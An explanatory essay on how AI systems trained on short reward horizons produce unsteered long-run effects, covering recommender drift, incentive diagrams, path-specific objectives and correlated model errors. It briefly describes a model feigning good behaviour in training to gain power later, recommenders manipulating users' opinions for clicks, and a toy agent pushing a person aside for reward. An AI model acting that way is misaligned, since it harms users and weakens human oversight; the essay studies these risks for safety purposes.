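# Long-run side effects of AI systems trained on short horizons

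## What is a short training horizon, and what does it leave out?

Developers train many AI systems on feedback that arrives quickly. A news recommender gets its score when a reader clicks or scrolls past, a chatbot when someone rates its answer, and a coding assistant when the tests pass or fail. The systems' actions continue to have consequences long after the score arrives. Readers develop new interests, and software that an assistant patched in an afternoon may run for ten years. These later consequences are the long-run side effects of short-horizon training. The training did not select for them, because the feedback contained no information about them. Describing them exactly requires a few terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score.

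### How training scores an action

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that interacts with an environment. At each step, the agent chooses an action using a rule called its policy, and the environment responds. A reward function assigns a number, called the reward, to that action in that situation. Training searches for the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards.

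Many tasks divide into episodes, which are runs with a beginning and an end, such as games of chess. Murphy also mentions conversations with a chatbot, whose length depends on what both parties write. In the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto assume that each episode starts independently of how the last one ended. This is true of chess, where the board is reset for each game, but a person who starts a new conversation with a chatbot brings whatever she took away from the previous one.

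Within an episode, rewards may count for less the later they arrive. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward's weight shrinks for each step of delay, so that a reward k steps away has weight γ^k. Training then maximizes the expected value of

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the current step and r₁ the reward for the next. (Some textbooks count the steps from one instead of zero, which shifts the exponent and changes nothing else.) At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and researchers call such an agent myopic. At γ = 1 every reward in the episode counts in full.

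For any γ below 1, the weights 1, γ, γ², … sum to 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, a common setting in simulated robotics, the sum is 100, so *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives 100 steps as a rule of thumb for how far ahead such an agent looks. Rewards beyond 100 steps still count. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines an effective horizon more carefully, as the number of steps that holds all but a chosen fraction ε of the total weight. For a constant γ, this is log ε / log γ, rounded up. At γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps hold only about 63 per cent of the weight, and it takes 459 steps to hold 99 per cent. Much further out, the weight is negligible. Li, Toro Icarte and colleagues point out in *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (2022) that a reward of 1 a thousand steps away counts for about 0.00004.

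The length of this horizon in real time depends on how long each step lasts. In Murphy's example, a step lasts a tenth of a second, so γ = 0.95 corresponds to two seconds. If the same agent made one decision a day, the horizon would be about twenty days.

People often train on a short horizon, even when the real aim lies further off, because long horizons make training unstable. Li and colleagues trained simulated robots to visit fifteen zones, each with its own deadline, in episodes of up to 2,000 steps. They wanted the highest undiscounted total reward, but a standard algorithm did better on that measure when they trained it with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 than with γ = 1. The sum of so many rewards varies widely from run to run, which makes it hard for the algorithm to learn from. After they modified the algorithm to cope with this variation, undiscounted training beat the standard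 discounted version on the task with deadlines, so discounting had been lowering the robots' total reward.

Lengthening the horizon does not always bring steady improvement. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a toy example of a fork where going right pays 0, then 50, then −50. With a discount factor of γ, the discounted value of going right is 50γ − 50γ², which is zero at γ = 0, rises to 12.5 at γ = 0.5 and falls back to zero at γ = 1. An agent with a very small or very large γ goes left, while an agent with a γ in between goes right, gains 50 and loses it a step later.

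### Credit, planning and consequences

The training horizon is how long after an action rewards can still count towards its evaluation in training. The discount factor and the length of an episode usually set it, though this depends on the algorithm. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a study of whether AI systems might feign good behaviour during training in order to gain power later, explains the horizon in terms of gradients, the small numerical corrections to a policy that an algorithm computes from the results of the policy's actions. If nothing that happens more than an hour after an action can influence those corrections, training puts no direct pressure on the policy to take account of anything later. A training run that starts on 1 January and finishes on 1 July therefore has a horizon of at most six months, and perhaps a far shorter one.

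The designers' definition of an episode is a poor guide to the training horizon. Carlsmith gives the example of a language model that learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Its training horizon extends beyond a single token, because the usual architecture allows the computation at one token to help predict later ones, and training favours computation that helps predict both the next token and those after it.

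The period a policy can plan for may differ from the period its rewards cover. For example, a language model can draft a thirty-year pension plan and receive its entire reward a minute later from a rater who liked the draft. A short training horizon also does not guarantee that the system's own aims, if it has any, will be short-sighted. Carlsmith imagines a model trained to collect gold coins within ten minutes that acquires the goal of collecting as many as possible over all time, since the two goals may earn it the same reward. The online essay *Open Problems with Myopia* likewise warns that myopic training alone does not ensure myopic cognition.

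Another span is the time over which a policy's actions affect the world. No setting in the training code limits it, and of these spans only the training horizon is short by construction. The span of a policy's effects can also differ from its planning span. A simple recommender that counts clicks plans nothing, yet its choices may shape a reader's habits for years. An elaborate thirty-year plan may be filed away and affect nobody.

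### A recommender rewarded per click

An early, well-documented news recommender shows how a short training horizon leaves out later consequences. Yahoo's front page used to highlight a handful of stories from a pool that human editors kept up to date. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) presents an algorithm that chose among these stories for each visitor, with the aim of maximizing total clicks. On a record of more than 33 million events, it drew 12.5 per cent more clicks than an algorithm that ignored information about the reader. In a companion paper, *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010), an article's expected payoff is simply its click-through rate, the share of viewers who click on it.

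A contextual bandit, the kind of model named in the first title, has about the shortest horizon a learning system can have. The algorithm receives a context (here, the reader and the available articles), acts, collects one reward and moves on to the next context. By definition, the next context does not depend on what the algorithm did in this one; as Murphy puts it, the agent "has no effect on the external environment". For a reader who visits every day, this assumption is plainly made for convenience. It may do little harm over an afternoon, but it means that the model cannot represent any effect the articles have on the reader.

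Suppose a crime story gets six clicks per hundred views and a report on the town council gets five. Training moves the policy towards crime stories. Suppose also that a year of crime stories leaves readers less interested in local politics. The larger share of crime stories and the extra clicks are steered effects, because training selected for them when they raised the reward. The change in readers' interests is an unsteered effect, because the policy's actions cause it but it had no influence on the training signal.

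We can see which effect shapes the policy by reversing each in turn. Suppose a year of crime stories had instead left readers keener on council stories. The clicks on this June's stories would still be six against five, so training would make the same corrections in June and arrive at the same preference for crime. But if the council stories had got more clicks in June, the policy would have moved towards them.

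By the following June, the readers have changed and click differently, and the recommender learns from those clicks. The data therefore reflect the drift, but they don't link it to the stories that changed the readers. Training adapts the policy to the readers who now visit, without rewarding or penalizing it for the previous June's recommendations, which helped cause the drift.

People can also score an output on the effects they predict it will have. An editor who expects crime stories to sour the readership might give them low scores on the day, and training would then favour fewer of them. Carlsmith discusses such supervisors but chooses not to extend his definition of the horizon to cover them, because their corrections respond to a forecast and not to the event. Steered effects can be treated the same way, because training selects for whatever the forecaster approves of. If the editor's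 forecast is wrong, the actual change in the readers remains unsteered.

### The comparison with smoke

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls outside the accounts of whoever causes it. The usual example is factory smoke, which the neighbours pay for in laundry and doctors' bills. Those costs don't appear in the factory's accounts, so a manager who considers only the accounts has no reason to produce less smoke, or more. A reward for clicks leaves out the drift in readers' interests in much the same way.

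The comparison with pollution is inexact, because a firm may know about its smoke. Its managers can see the chimney, its neighbours can sue, and if it keeps polluting, somebody has decided that it should. A short-horizon training signal contains no information about late effects, so the training process can neither weigh nor disregard them. This holds even when the system has learned about such effects from other data. A language model may have learned from its training text how news diets affect people, but a reward per click doesn't train it to use that information in either direction.

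Unlike smoke, which is an externality because it harms other people, a recommender's late effects may harm the company that runs it, if bored readers leave after a year. Training leaves out whatever its signal doesn't cover, which may include the company's own future revenue.

### Late effects and unmeasured effects

A longer horizon could in principle fix the last case, the bored readers. If a year of crime stories makes someone click less next spring, the training signal misses the lost clicks only because they come after the horizon, since the reward already counts clicks. Such effects are late effects. Unmeasured effects are those that no reward term measures at any horizon. For example, the same reader might come to believe her town is far more dangerous than it is. Clicks don't record that belief, so no choice of γ would bring it into the training signal.

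One change in a person can have both kinds of result. The frightened reader may also give up the news altogether, and her lost clicks are then a late effect of the same stories. Extending the horizon to a year would count the lost clicks but still leave out her fear. Training would also begin to steer the late effect, favouring whatever turns readers into people who click more, whether or not that is good for them.

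Beliefs, skills and habits of reliance are hard to write into a reward, and AI systems can alter all of them while doing tasks that someone scores within minutes. Gradual loss of control is a slow decline in people's ability to direct institutions and AI systems, without a single takeover event. It might come about through many small changes in what people believe, what they can still do for themselves and which decisions they hand over, none of which looks decisive at the time. Unsteered effects, which training neither encourages nor discourages, could cancel out across millions of users or build up for years without making anyone's score worse. It is unclear whether they are a central mechanism of gradual loss of control or a minor one.

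## Why does a system change things it has no incentive to change?

Training with a short horizon neither rewards nor penalises a policy for its late effects, but those effects can still follow a regular pattern. If the action that earns the most reward today also does damage next year, training will favour that action and the damage will come with it. Similarly, someone who always books the cheapest flight takes off before dawn more often than other travellers, even though she never looks at the departure time.

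### What the training update contains

Many reinforcement learning systems learn by policy gradients. The policy has adjustable numbers, its parameters θ, and gives each available action a probability, written π(a|s) for action a in situation s. The system tries an action and collects rewards, and the algorithm then adjusts θ to make well-rewarded actions more probable. In the simplest version, with a training horizon of three rewards, the correction for an action at step 0 is

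Δθ = α · (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂) · ∇ log π(a|s)

The last factor is the direction in which θ must move to make the action more probable, the small constant α sets the size of the move, and the term in brackets is the action's score. Most practical versions subtract an average score from the term in brackets, so actions with below-average scores become less probable.

This formula does not include r₃ or any later reward. If two actions lead to the same first three rewards, they therefore get the same correction, even if one destroys a reader's trust at step 3 and the other strengthens it.

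Rewards from step 3 onwards score only later actions, just as the following June's clicks scored only that June's stories in the news example. An update for total reward over the whole run would also credit or blame the action at step 0 for them. (Some algorithms replace part of the bracket with a learned estimate of future rewards. If the estimate covers rewards after step 2, those rewards count too, and the training horizon is longer than three.)

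A short calculation shows how late effects can nevertheless move in one direction. Suppose each action i has a score Rᵢ inside the horizon and a later effect Lᵢ on something such as trust, and the policy chooses action i with probability pᵢ. Under one simple learning rule, pᵢ grows at the rate pᵢ(Rᵢ − R̄), where R̄ is the policy's average score, so actions that score above average gain ground. L does not appear in the rule. But the policy's average late effect, which is the sum of pᵢLᵢ over all actions, then changes at the rate

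Σ pᵢ(Rᵢ − R̄)Lᵢ = Cov(R, L)

The covariance of score and late effect on trust across the actions is negative if high-scoring actions tend to harm trust, positive if they tend to build it, and zero if there is no such tendency. Training leaves the average effect on trust unchanged only when this covariance is zero.

### A system that wears away trust

For example, a system might choose between two actions at every step, with users' trust, T, starting at 1. Action A, such as showing a slightly exaggerated headline, gives a reward of 1.0 × T and multiplies T by 0.99. Action B gives a reward of 0.9 × T and leaves T unchanged. A system trained with a horizon of one reward always picks A, because 1.0T is greater than 0.9T at every level of trust.

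| Steps | Trust left under always A | Total reward, always A | Total reward, always B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 9.6 | 9.0 |
| 22 | 0.80 | 19.84 | 19.80 |
| 23 | 0.79 | 20.64 | 20.70 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 63.4 | 90.0 |

Always choosing A beats always choosing B only in runs of up to 22 steps. After 100 steps of A, trust has fallen to about 0.37, and the system has collected 63 instead of the 90 it could have had.

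Developers would find no reason to switch to B in the measurements from any given day. On the twelfth step, A yields a reward of about 0.895, already less than the 0.9 that a system using only B would get. But the trust is gone by then, so switching to B on that day would reduce the reward further, to about 0.81. In a side-by-side test on the same users, A's reward is higher than B's by a ninth every time.

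As with the crime stories, reversing the late effect would not change the choice. If A raised trust by one per cent each time, the system would still always pick A, and trust would reach 2.7 after 100 steps.

A long enough horizon changes the choice. Picking A gains 0.1T immediately but reduces all later rewards by one per cent, so A stops being worthwhile when the discounted future rewards exceed 10T. That happens at a discount factor of about 0.917, or a horizon of about twelve steps by the usual rule of thumb.

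### When changing something is a means to more reward

A horizon-one system wears trust away without gaining anything from the loss, while another system might damage trust because the damage itself brings reward. Researchers who study incentives distinguish these cases with causal influence diagrams. These diagrams represent a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows. One node is the agent's decision, some are utilities (the rewards that add up to the agent's total), and the rest are other features of the world. An arrow means that one node directly affects another, and the arrows never form a loop.

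Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use these diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive. Informally, the agent has one over a variable X if it would matter to the agent's reward to choose its influence on X separately from everything else its decision does. Formally, the incentive exists if, for every optimal policy, some alternative decision d gives

E[U with X as if d] ≠ E[U]

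where U is the total utility. On the left-hand side, X takes the value it would have had under decision d, while the rest of the world responds to the decision that the agent really made.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the mixed case with a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. Putting it online affects students' test results directly, and indirectly by changing how many of them attend. The mixed case is the test result if the lecture stays offline but attendance is what it would have been with the lecture online. If that result differs from the actual one, the lecturer's decision affects test results through attendance.

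Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to a utility. Without such a chain, either the decision cannot change X or X cannot change the utility. In the lecturer's case, attendance lies on such a chain, but student illness does not, because the lecturer has no influence over it even though it affects the tests. The theorem only establishes what a diagram allows, so even when there is a chain, the incentive may not exist in every situation the diagram could describe.

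In the trust example, the diagram depends on the horizon. With one reward, the chain from the action ends at later trust, because no utility node lies beyond it. With two rewards, later trust affects the second reward. Picking A twice then brings 1.00 + 0.99 = 1.99. If the system could take A's first reward while trust stayed as B would have left it, the total would be 2.00. Because these totals differ, there is an instrumental control incentive on trust. The system still picks A, since starting with B would bring only 1.90. A system can thus have an incentive to preserve something and still change it for a larger immediate gain. The diagrams can't show which will happen, because, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, they show which incentives are possible but not how strong each one is.

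The main example is a recommender rewarded for clicks. The posts it shows affect users' opinions, which affect what users click on, so the recommender may gain clicks by changing people's minds. For instance, more emotional users might be easier to predict, which would make posts that stir up strong feelings worth showing. The proposed remedy is to reward the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, so that changing those opinions earns no extra reward.

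An invented example shows what the remedy achieves. Suppose a recommender picks two posts for a reader in advance. The reader has a 50 per cent chance of clicking on a gardening post and a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a post about a conspiracy theory, but anyone who clicks on the first conspiracy post is certain to click on another. Two gardening posts bring 1.0 expected clicks, and two conspiracy posts bring 0.4 + 0.4 + (0.6 × 0.4) = 1.04. A recommender scored on actual clicks for both posts will therefore choose the conspiracy posts. If it is scored on the clicks expected from the reader's original opinions, two conspiracy posts score only 0.8, so it will choose the gardening posts.

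The remedy would not protect the reader if the conspiracy post had a 60 per cent chance of a click from the start. The recommender would then show it for its immediate appeal, and the reader's opinions would change as before. Taking opinions out of the reward removes the arrow from opinions to utility. No choice of reward can remove the arrow from posts to opinions, because it represents how people react to what they read. Everitt and colleagues say explicitly that their condition does not cover side effects. Every optimal policy may affect a variable in the same way even if there is no instrumental control incentive on it.

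### Definitions that include side effects

Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), adds a wider concept, the impact incentive, which covers an agent's tendency to influence a variable either as a means to more utility or as a side effect. In the trust example, the only optimal policy at horizon one erodes trust, so there is an impact incentive on trust but no instrumental control incentive. The word "incentive" is slightly misleading here, since the system gains nothing from the loss of trust within the horizon.

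A stricter test than either is whether the policy's advantage depends on its effect. *Agent Incentives* treats intention as more refined than the instrumental control incentive, and *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) restates a definition of intention that goes back to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. Roughly, an agent intends to influence a variable if it would be willing to switch to some other policy once its effect on that variable was certain to happen anyway. The test implies nothing about consciousness because it compares only the payoffs of policies.

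At horizon one, the system fails this test because it would still pick A, which gives more reward, even if trust were going to fall by one per cent whatever it did. The same is true at horizon two, although an instrumental control incentive exists there. At horizon fifty, the system starts with B, but it would switch to A if trust were certain to hold up anyway. The long-horizon system therefore intends to preserve trust, in this technical sense, while the systems with horizons of one and two reduce trust without intending to.

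Influence can also be defined without reference to optimal policies or payoffs, as the difference between what happens under the system's policy and what would have happened under an inaction policy, which does nothing. If trust stays at 1 when the system is idle, always picking A lowers it by 0.63 after 100 steps, to 0.37. But if trust would have fallen by half a per cent per step anyway, it would have reached 0.61 without the system, so the system's influence is the difference of 0.24. This definition covers both accidents and deliberate manipulation, and it works for badly trained systems, whose behaviour may be far from optimal.

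The weak point of measuring a recommender's influence against inaction is that someone has to decide what counts as inaction. For a news site, it could literally mean a blank page, but it could also mean showing the newest stories first or a random selection. Readers' interests will develop differently under each, so the measured influence will depend on which one is chosen.

### When the data cannot separate two causes

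Designers can easily remove an arrow from a diagram, but a trained system has to estimate what would happen without that arrow from data in which the arrow was always present. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) credits Armstrong and Gorman (2021) with identifying the resulting problem, which is that a system might systematically influence a variable even with no incentive to do so.

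In Armstrong and Gorman's example, an algorithm matches new players of a mobile game with opponents and earns more when players buy expensive items. If a newcomer loses to a stronger player who carries an expensive weapon, he may conclude that the weapon decided the match and buy one himself. To remove the incentive to mislead him, the designers score the algorithm by what he would have bought if the match had not changed his ranking of the weapons.

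Suppose the game offers a longsword and a flashier sword that costs more but works no better, and the newcomer knows this. He learns that swords are useful whichever of the two his opponent carries. With his original ranking, he would buy the longsword either way, so the algorithm gains nothing by matching him against an opponent with the flashy sword, and the remedy works.

The remedy may stop working if the weapon is an equally flashy mace instead of the sword, because a mace needs different skills. A newcomer who loses to an opponent with a mace ranks maces more highly and also begins to learn how to use one. To score this match, the algorithm needs to predict what a player with the new skill and the old ranking would buy, but in the data the skill and the ranking always change together. One model that fits the data attributes the purchase to the ranking, and under that model the remedy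 works. Another model fits equally well but attributes the purchase to the skill, so restoring the old ranking does not change the predicted purchase, and the algorithm keeps matching newcomers against opponents with maces.

More data may not solve the problem. A few players might acquire the skill without changing their ranking, but they are likely to be unusual, such as an artist who buys the mace for its looks and ignores its power. The algorithm would then choose everyone's opponents based on that artist's data. Armstrong and Gorman expect this kind of problem whenever the two variables have mutual information, meaning that knowing one reveals something about the other.

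The researchers they criticised agreed that a system can influence a variable as a side effect even without an incentive to control it, especially when the variable and the utility are statistically dependent. They maintained that the concept identifies an agent's instrumental goals, but renamed it to avoid misunderstanding. Carey and colleagues had called it a "control incentive" in 2020, and the 2021 paper uses the word "instrumental" to distinguish it from control as a side effect. Armstrong replied that the danger was greater, because when the variable and the utility share mutual information, a system can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. He concluded that the remedy does not work.

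The theorem about chains of arrows still holds despite the objection, because it describes optimal behaviour in a causal model known to be correct, and the matching algorithm in the example has learned an incorrect one. The objection seems right as a criticism of the remedy. Several models will often fit the logged behaviour a system learns from, and the system can't tell from the diagram which one is correct. Designers could also hold the player's skill at its old level, but they would have to know in advance that skill mattered, and they would need to know the same about the next variable.

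Carey and colleagues had warned in 2020 that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable serves as a proxy for it. For recommenders, they suggested training the model that predicts clicks on data from users who had each seen only one post, so that its predictions could not reflect the influence of earlier posts. A site that did this could not train the model on most of its data about regular readers.

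### Delicate states and stable ones

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt ask which parts of the world need this kind of protection and when removing the incentive is enough. They call a state delicate if it is subtle, meaning hard to write a reward for, and manipulable, meaning deliberate action can easily cause harm. Their example is a person's political beliefs. Nobody would want to specify which beliefs a recommender should reward, and somebody who sets out to change those beliefs could do real damage.

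A state can be subtle because there is no acceptable ranking of its possible values, as with political views, or because designers can't describe a ranking they believe in. The law may forbid rewarding a system for changing the state. For example, a trading system's profits may depend on a market price, but deliberately influencing that price could count as market manipulation. Sometimes a reward would be unenforceable because the state is the machinery that computes it, so an agent that altered the machinery would escape the penalty. Designers may also leave a state out of the reward to keep roles separate, much as a judge applies the law without weighing the political consequences.

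Leaving the delicate state out of the reward does not by itself remove the incentive to change it. If a reader's beliefs affect what she clicks on, a system rewarded for clicks has an incentive to change her beliefs, even though the reward doesn't include them.

Removing the incentive to change a state makes the system safe only if the state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at the state are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a state that is manipulable but stable to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed the right way in the right places but survives random fumbling, or even use as a mallet. They also draw on the distinction between safety and security in computing. Requiring a programmer to type out a command in full before deleting a project protects against slips but not against an intruder, while a secret password protects against both. Their method suits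 systems that resemble the typed command, where accidents are rare but deliberate attacks are easy.

The trust example fails this condition. At horizon one, the system has no incentive to influence trust, so there is none to remove, yet trust still falls to 0.37. At horizon fifty, the incentive exists and protects trust, because it is why the system picks B. Removing an incentive to control something also removes any incentive to look after it. If the designers now declare trust delicate and score each action as if it had no effect on trust, A scores higher than B at every step, and the system goes back to wearing trust away.

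### Scoring an action without its effect on the delicate state

The method that Farquhar and colleagues propose is a path-specific objective. It divides the state of the world into a delicate part, Z, and a robust part, S, which the agent may influence freely. To score an action a, the designers choose a default action ā and calculate

U(a, with Z as it would have been under ā)

The agent gets credit for every effect of its action a on the reward, except those that pass through the delicate state Z. In this calculation, Z no longer depends on the action, so no causal path runs from the action through Z to the reward, and the agent has no instrumental control incentive over Z. Unlike methods that penalize an agent for changing its surroundings, this one does not reward the agent for keeping Z constant.

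The calculation needs an estimate of how Z would have developed by default, which designers can make in three ways. The most principled is to choose a trustworthy policy and simulate Z under it. If that is too difficult, they can use a rule of thumb for how Z tends to change from one step to the next. The crudest is to hold Z at its current value, which may be good enough when the state changes little. In each case, the estimate must not depend on the action being evaluated, or the incentive comes back.

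A toy problem shows how such an agent behaves. The agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gets it there late, for a reward of 1. The short path gives a reward of 10, but a person is standing in the way, beside a river. The agent can push the person into the river, changing the delicate state, which is the person's position. The push earns no reward in itself, but it opens the short path.

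An ordinary agent barges and takes the short path, for a total score of 10. A penalty of 11 for barging would reduce that to −1, but the aim is to avoid needing a penalty, because nobody knows how to write one for truly delicate states. An agent with the path-specific objective scores each action as if the person were still on the path. Barging and taking the short path then earn it nothing, so it takes the long path and scores 1.

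The agent still responds to changes that it did not seek. Farquhar and colleagues also gave it a one-in-ten chance of acting at random at each step. It sometimes barged the person into the river by accident, then took the short path that this opened. Its average reward rose from 1 to 1.43, while its score with the penalty for barging fell from 1 to 0.9. They regard this flexibility as desirable in many cases, because an agent that ignored the open path would do worse after an accident. But the accidents raised the agent's average reward, so anyone who compared agents on reward alone would prefer the one that sometimes acts at random.

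In this toy problem, an agent harms the person only by barging, and a sensible agent has no reason to barge without the incentive. The person's position is therefore stable apart from occasional slips. If the long path had run through a crowd beside the river, the same objective would not have protected anyone.

### Preferences that drift without an incentive

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on something closer to a real delicate state, using a simulated recommender that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, it draws users at random, with loyal types appearing more often, and the recommender, a small neural network, picks an article type for each user. The recommender earns 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. A click makes users of that type more loyal, and users are assumed to become more interested in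 whatever they have seen.

Each run trained twenty such recommenders for 2,000 steps, with ten recommendations per step. The networks learned from immediate clicks, and every ten steps the simulation replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. The designers treated users' preferences as delicate, but not their loyalty, because they thought a recommender may earn loyalty by serving people well but should not change their tastes. They applied the path-specific objective to the scores that decided which recommenders to copy. These scores had given recommenders an incentive to attract predictable users and make their tastes even more predictable.

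The experiment compared ordinary training with three versions of the path-specific objective, one for each way of estimating the default. Over 100 random seeds, all three slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, so the incentive had evidently caused part of it. The version using the simulated default policy slowed the drift slightly more than the others. None of the three meaningfully reduced accuracy, loyalty developed almost as it did under ordinary training, and training took less than 15 per cent longer.

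None of the versions stopped the drift, however. Preferences changed even under a completely random policy, because users in this simulation grow fonder of whatever they see. An accurate recommender also shows users the same topics more often, which moves their preferences faster, whether or not it is rewarded for doing so. The clicks select for accuracy, so this part of the drift comes with the steered effect, just as the loss of trust came with A's higher pay.

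The same link between accuracy and drift appeared with the original simulation's remedy, which moves recommenders to a different group of users at every step so that they do not benefit from the changes they cause. Preferences drifted less at first because the moves slowed learning. But the moves also kept the networks from overfitting to one group, which eventually made them more accurate, and by the end of training the drift was larger.

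The simulation is weak evidence about people because it assumes the response that causes the drift. Real readers also tire of topics, and some react against what they see. But the simulation does show that removing a system's incentive to cause an effect does not necessarily prevent the effect, and its setting is simple enough to identify what each mechanism does.

Applying a path-specific objective outside a simulation would be much harder. The designers would need a causal diagram of the real situation and a way to observe beliefs or tastes. Beyond a single step, they generally could not work out the relevant effects from experiments alone, so they would need a simulator or further assumptions. They would also have to decide which parts of a person's mind a system may influence, which Farquhar and colleagues treat as an ethical question.

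Even with a perfect calculation, designers would still need to establish that a state is stable. One harmful example is enough to show that a state is unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues know of no general way to prove that a state is stable, and they describe stability as an empirical matter of degree. They suggest that it may be reasonable to assume stability for systems that designers can isolate, such as the code that computes a reward, and for those that already withstand competing pressures. Political preferences might belong in the second group, since most people meet influences from many directions and can think critically about them. But the researchers also say this assumption could fail if the content that a user finds most interesting, given what she already believes, would also radicalize her. A recommender with no incentive to change her beliefs would still show it to her.

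## When do unsteered effects add up, and when do they cancel or fade?

Whether effects that nobody aims at average out depends on four conditions: bias, correlation, restoring force and irreversibility. For example, a chatbot may nudge one user towards a belief and the next away from it, and over millions of conversations these nudges may mostly cancel. Invented numbers can show how much each condition matters.

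### Bias: a slight lean in one direction

Suppose a chatbot holds n conversations, and each changes a user's trust in newspapers by μ on average, with a spread (standard deviation) of σ. If the changes are independent, they add up to

nμ, give or take σ√n

The drift, nμ, grows in proportion to the number of conversations, but the noise grows only with the square root of that number. If μ = 0.01 and σ = 1, the average change is a hundredth of the usual variation between conversations. After 100 conversations, the drift is 1 and the noise is 10. After 10,000, both are 100, and after a million, the drift is 10,000 and the noise is 1,000.

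Over enough conversations, then, the changes cancel only if μ is zero. Training that ignores trust does not make μ zero, as the example of exaggerated headlines showed. Developers can't know the size of μ without measuring it, and they would have to follow up about 40,000 conversations for an average change of 0.01 to be two standard errors from zero.

### Correlation: many copies of one model

Conversations with the same model are not independent, because they share its habits. If every pair of changes has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the total is

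nσ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 10,000 conversations and σ = 1, the spread is 100 when ρ is zero and about 1,005 when ρ is 0.01. So weak a correlation would be hard to notice between any two conversations, but there are roughly 50 million pairs, and each adds a little to the variance. For large n, the spread is close to nσ√ρ, so it grows in proportion to n, as a drift does, and averaging over more conversations no longer removes it.

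Correlation makes a large total more likely but doesn't determine its direction. For the users of one model, though, the result is much the same as bias. If a coding assistant happens to favour one software library, every copy favours it until the developer replaces the model. The effects cancel across generations if the next model favours another library, but not if both models learned the same preference from the same data.

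### Restoring force: how much gets undone

Many disturbed quantities recover. Users complain, competitors offer something better, and people forget. Suppose such a restoring force undoes a share k of any deviation at each step, while the system adds a push of μ. The deviation x then follows

next x = (1 − k)x + μ

and settles at μ/k, where the force undoes exactly as much as the system adds. For a push of 0.01, this gives:

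| Share undone per step (k) | Where the drift settles | Steps to get halfway there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 69 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 693 |
| 0 | never settles | – |

Doubling the push μ at k = 0.05 would move the resting point from 0.2 to 0.4. Cutting k to 0.001 with the original push would move it to 10. Halving k has the same effect on the resting point as doubling μ, but k can fall to zero, and then nothing stops the drift.

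A weakened restoring force can therefore matter more than a larger push, and tests of the AI system alone would not detect it. Suppose a newspaper dismisses the editors who used to correct its recommender's mistakes. The recommender behaves as before, but its effects now build up. The difference is also small at first. After ten steps, the deviation is 0.08 with k = 0.05 and 0.10 with k = 0.001.

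### Irreversibility: thresholds that work one way

Some changes stay once they have gone far enough. A firm that loses the last employee who understood an old program can't recover that knowledge by switching off its coding assistant. With such a threshold, even unbiased effects can add up. If the total of n independent, unbiased changes wanders freely, its chance of having passed a threshold a at some point is about twice its chance of lying beyond a at the end:

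P(ever beyond a) ≈ 2 × P(beyond a after n steps)

With σ = 1, n = 10,000 and a = 100, the total ends beyond the threshold in about 16 per cent of cases but crosses it at some point in about 32 per cent. If crossing were reversible, half of the totals that crossed would be back on the safe side by the end.

Timing also matters when a restoring force weakens. Suppose the point of no return lies at 5. At k = 0.05, the drift settles at 0.2, far below that point. At k = 0.001, the drift passes 5 after about 700 steps, and rehiring the editors after that is too late. Farquhar and colleagues require a delicate state to be stable, which amounts to assuming that undirected pushes stop well short of such a point.

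### How alike are different models?

We can't assume that the correlation between the effects would be negligible if people used many different models, because studies have found that different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the rate was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

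Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Their measure subtracts the agreement expected of two independent models with the same accuracy. However, random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers tempt people as well as models. The figures show that the models are not independent, but not that they are more alike than people are.

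Shared mistakes limit the benefit of consulting several models. If fifteen models were each right 80 per cent of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right more than 99 per cent of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option in 87 per cent of cases on average.

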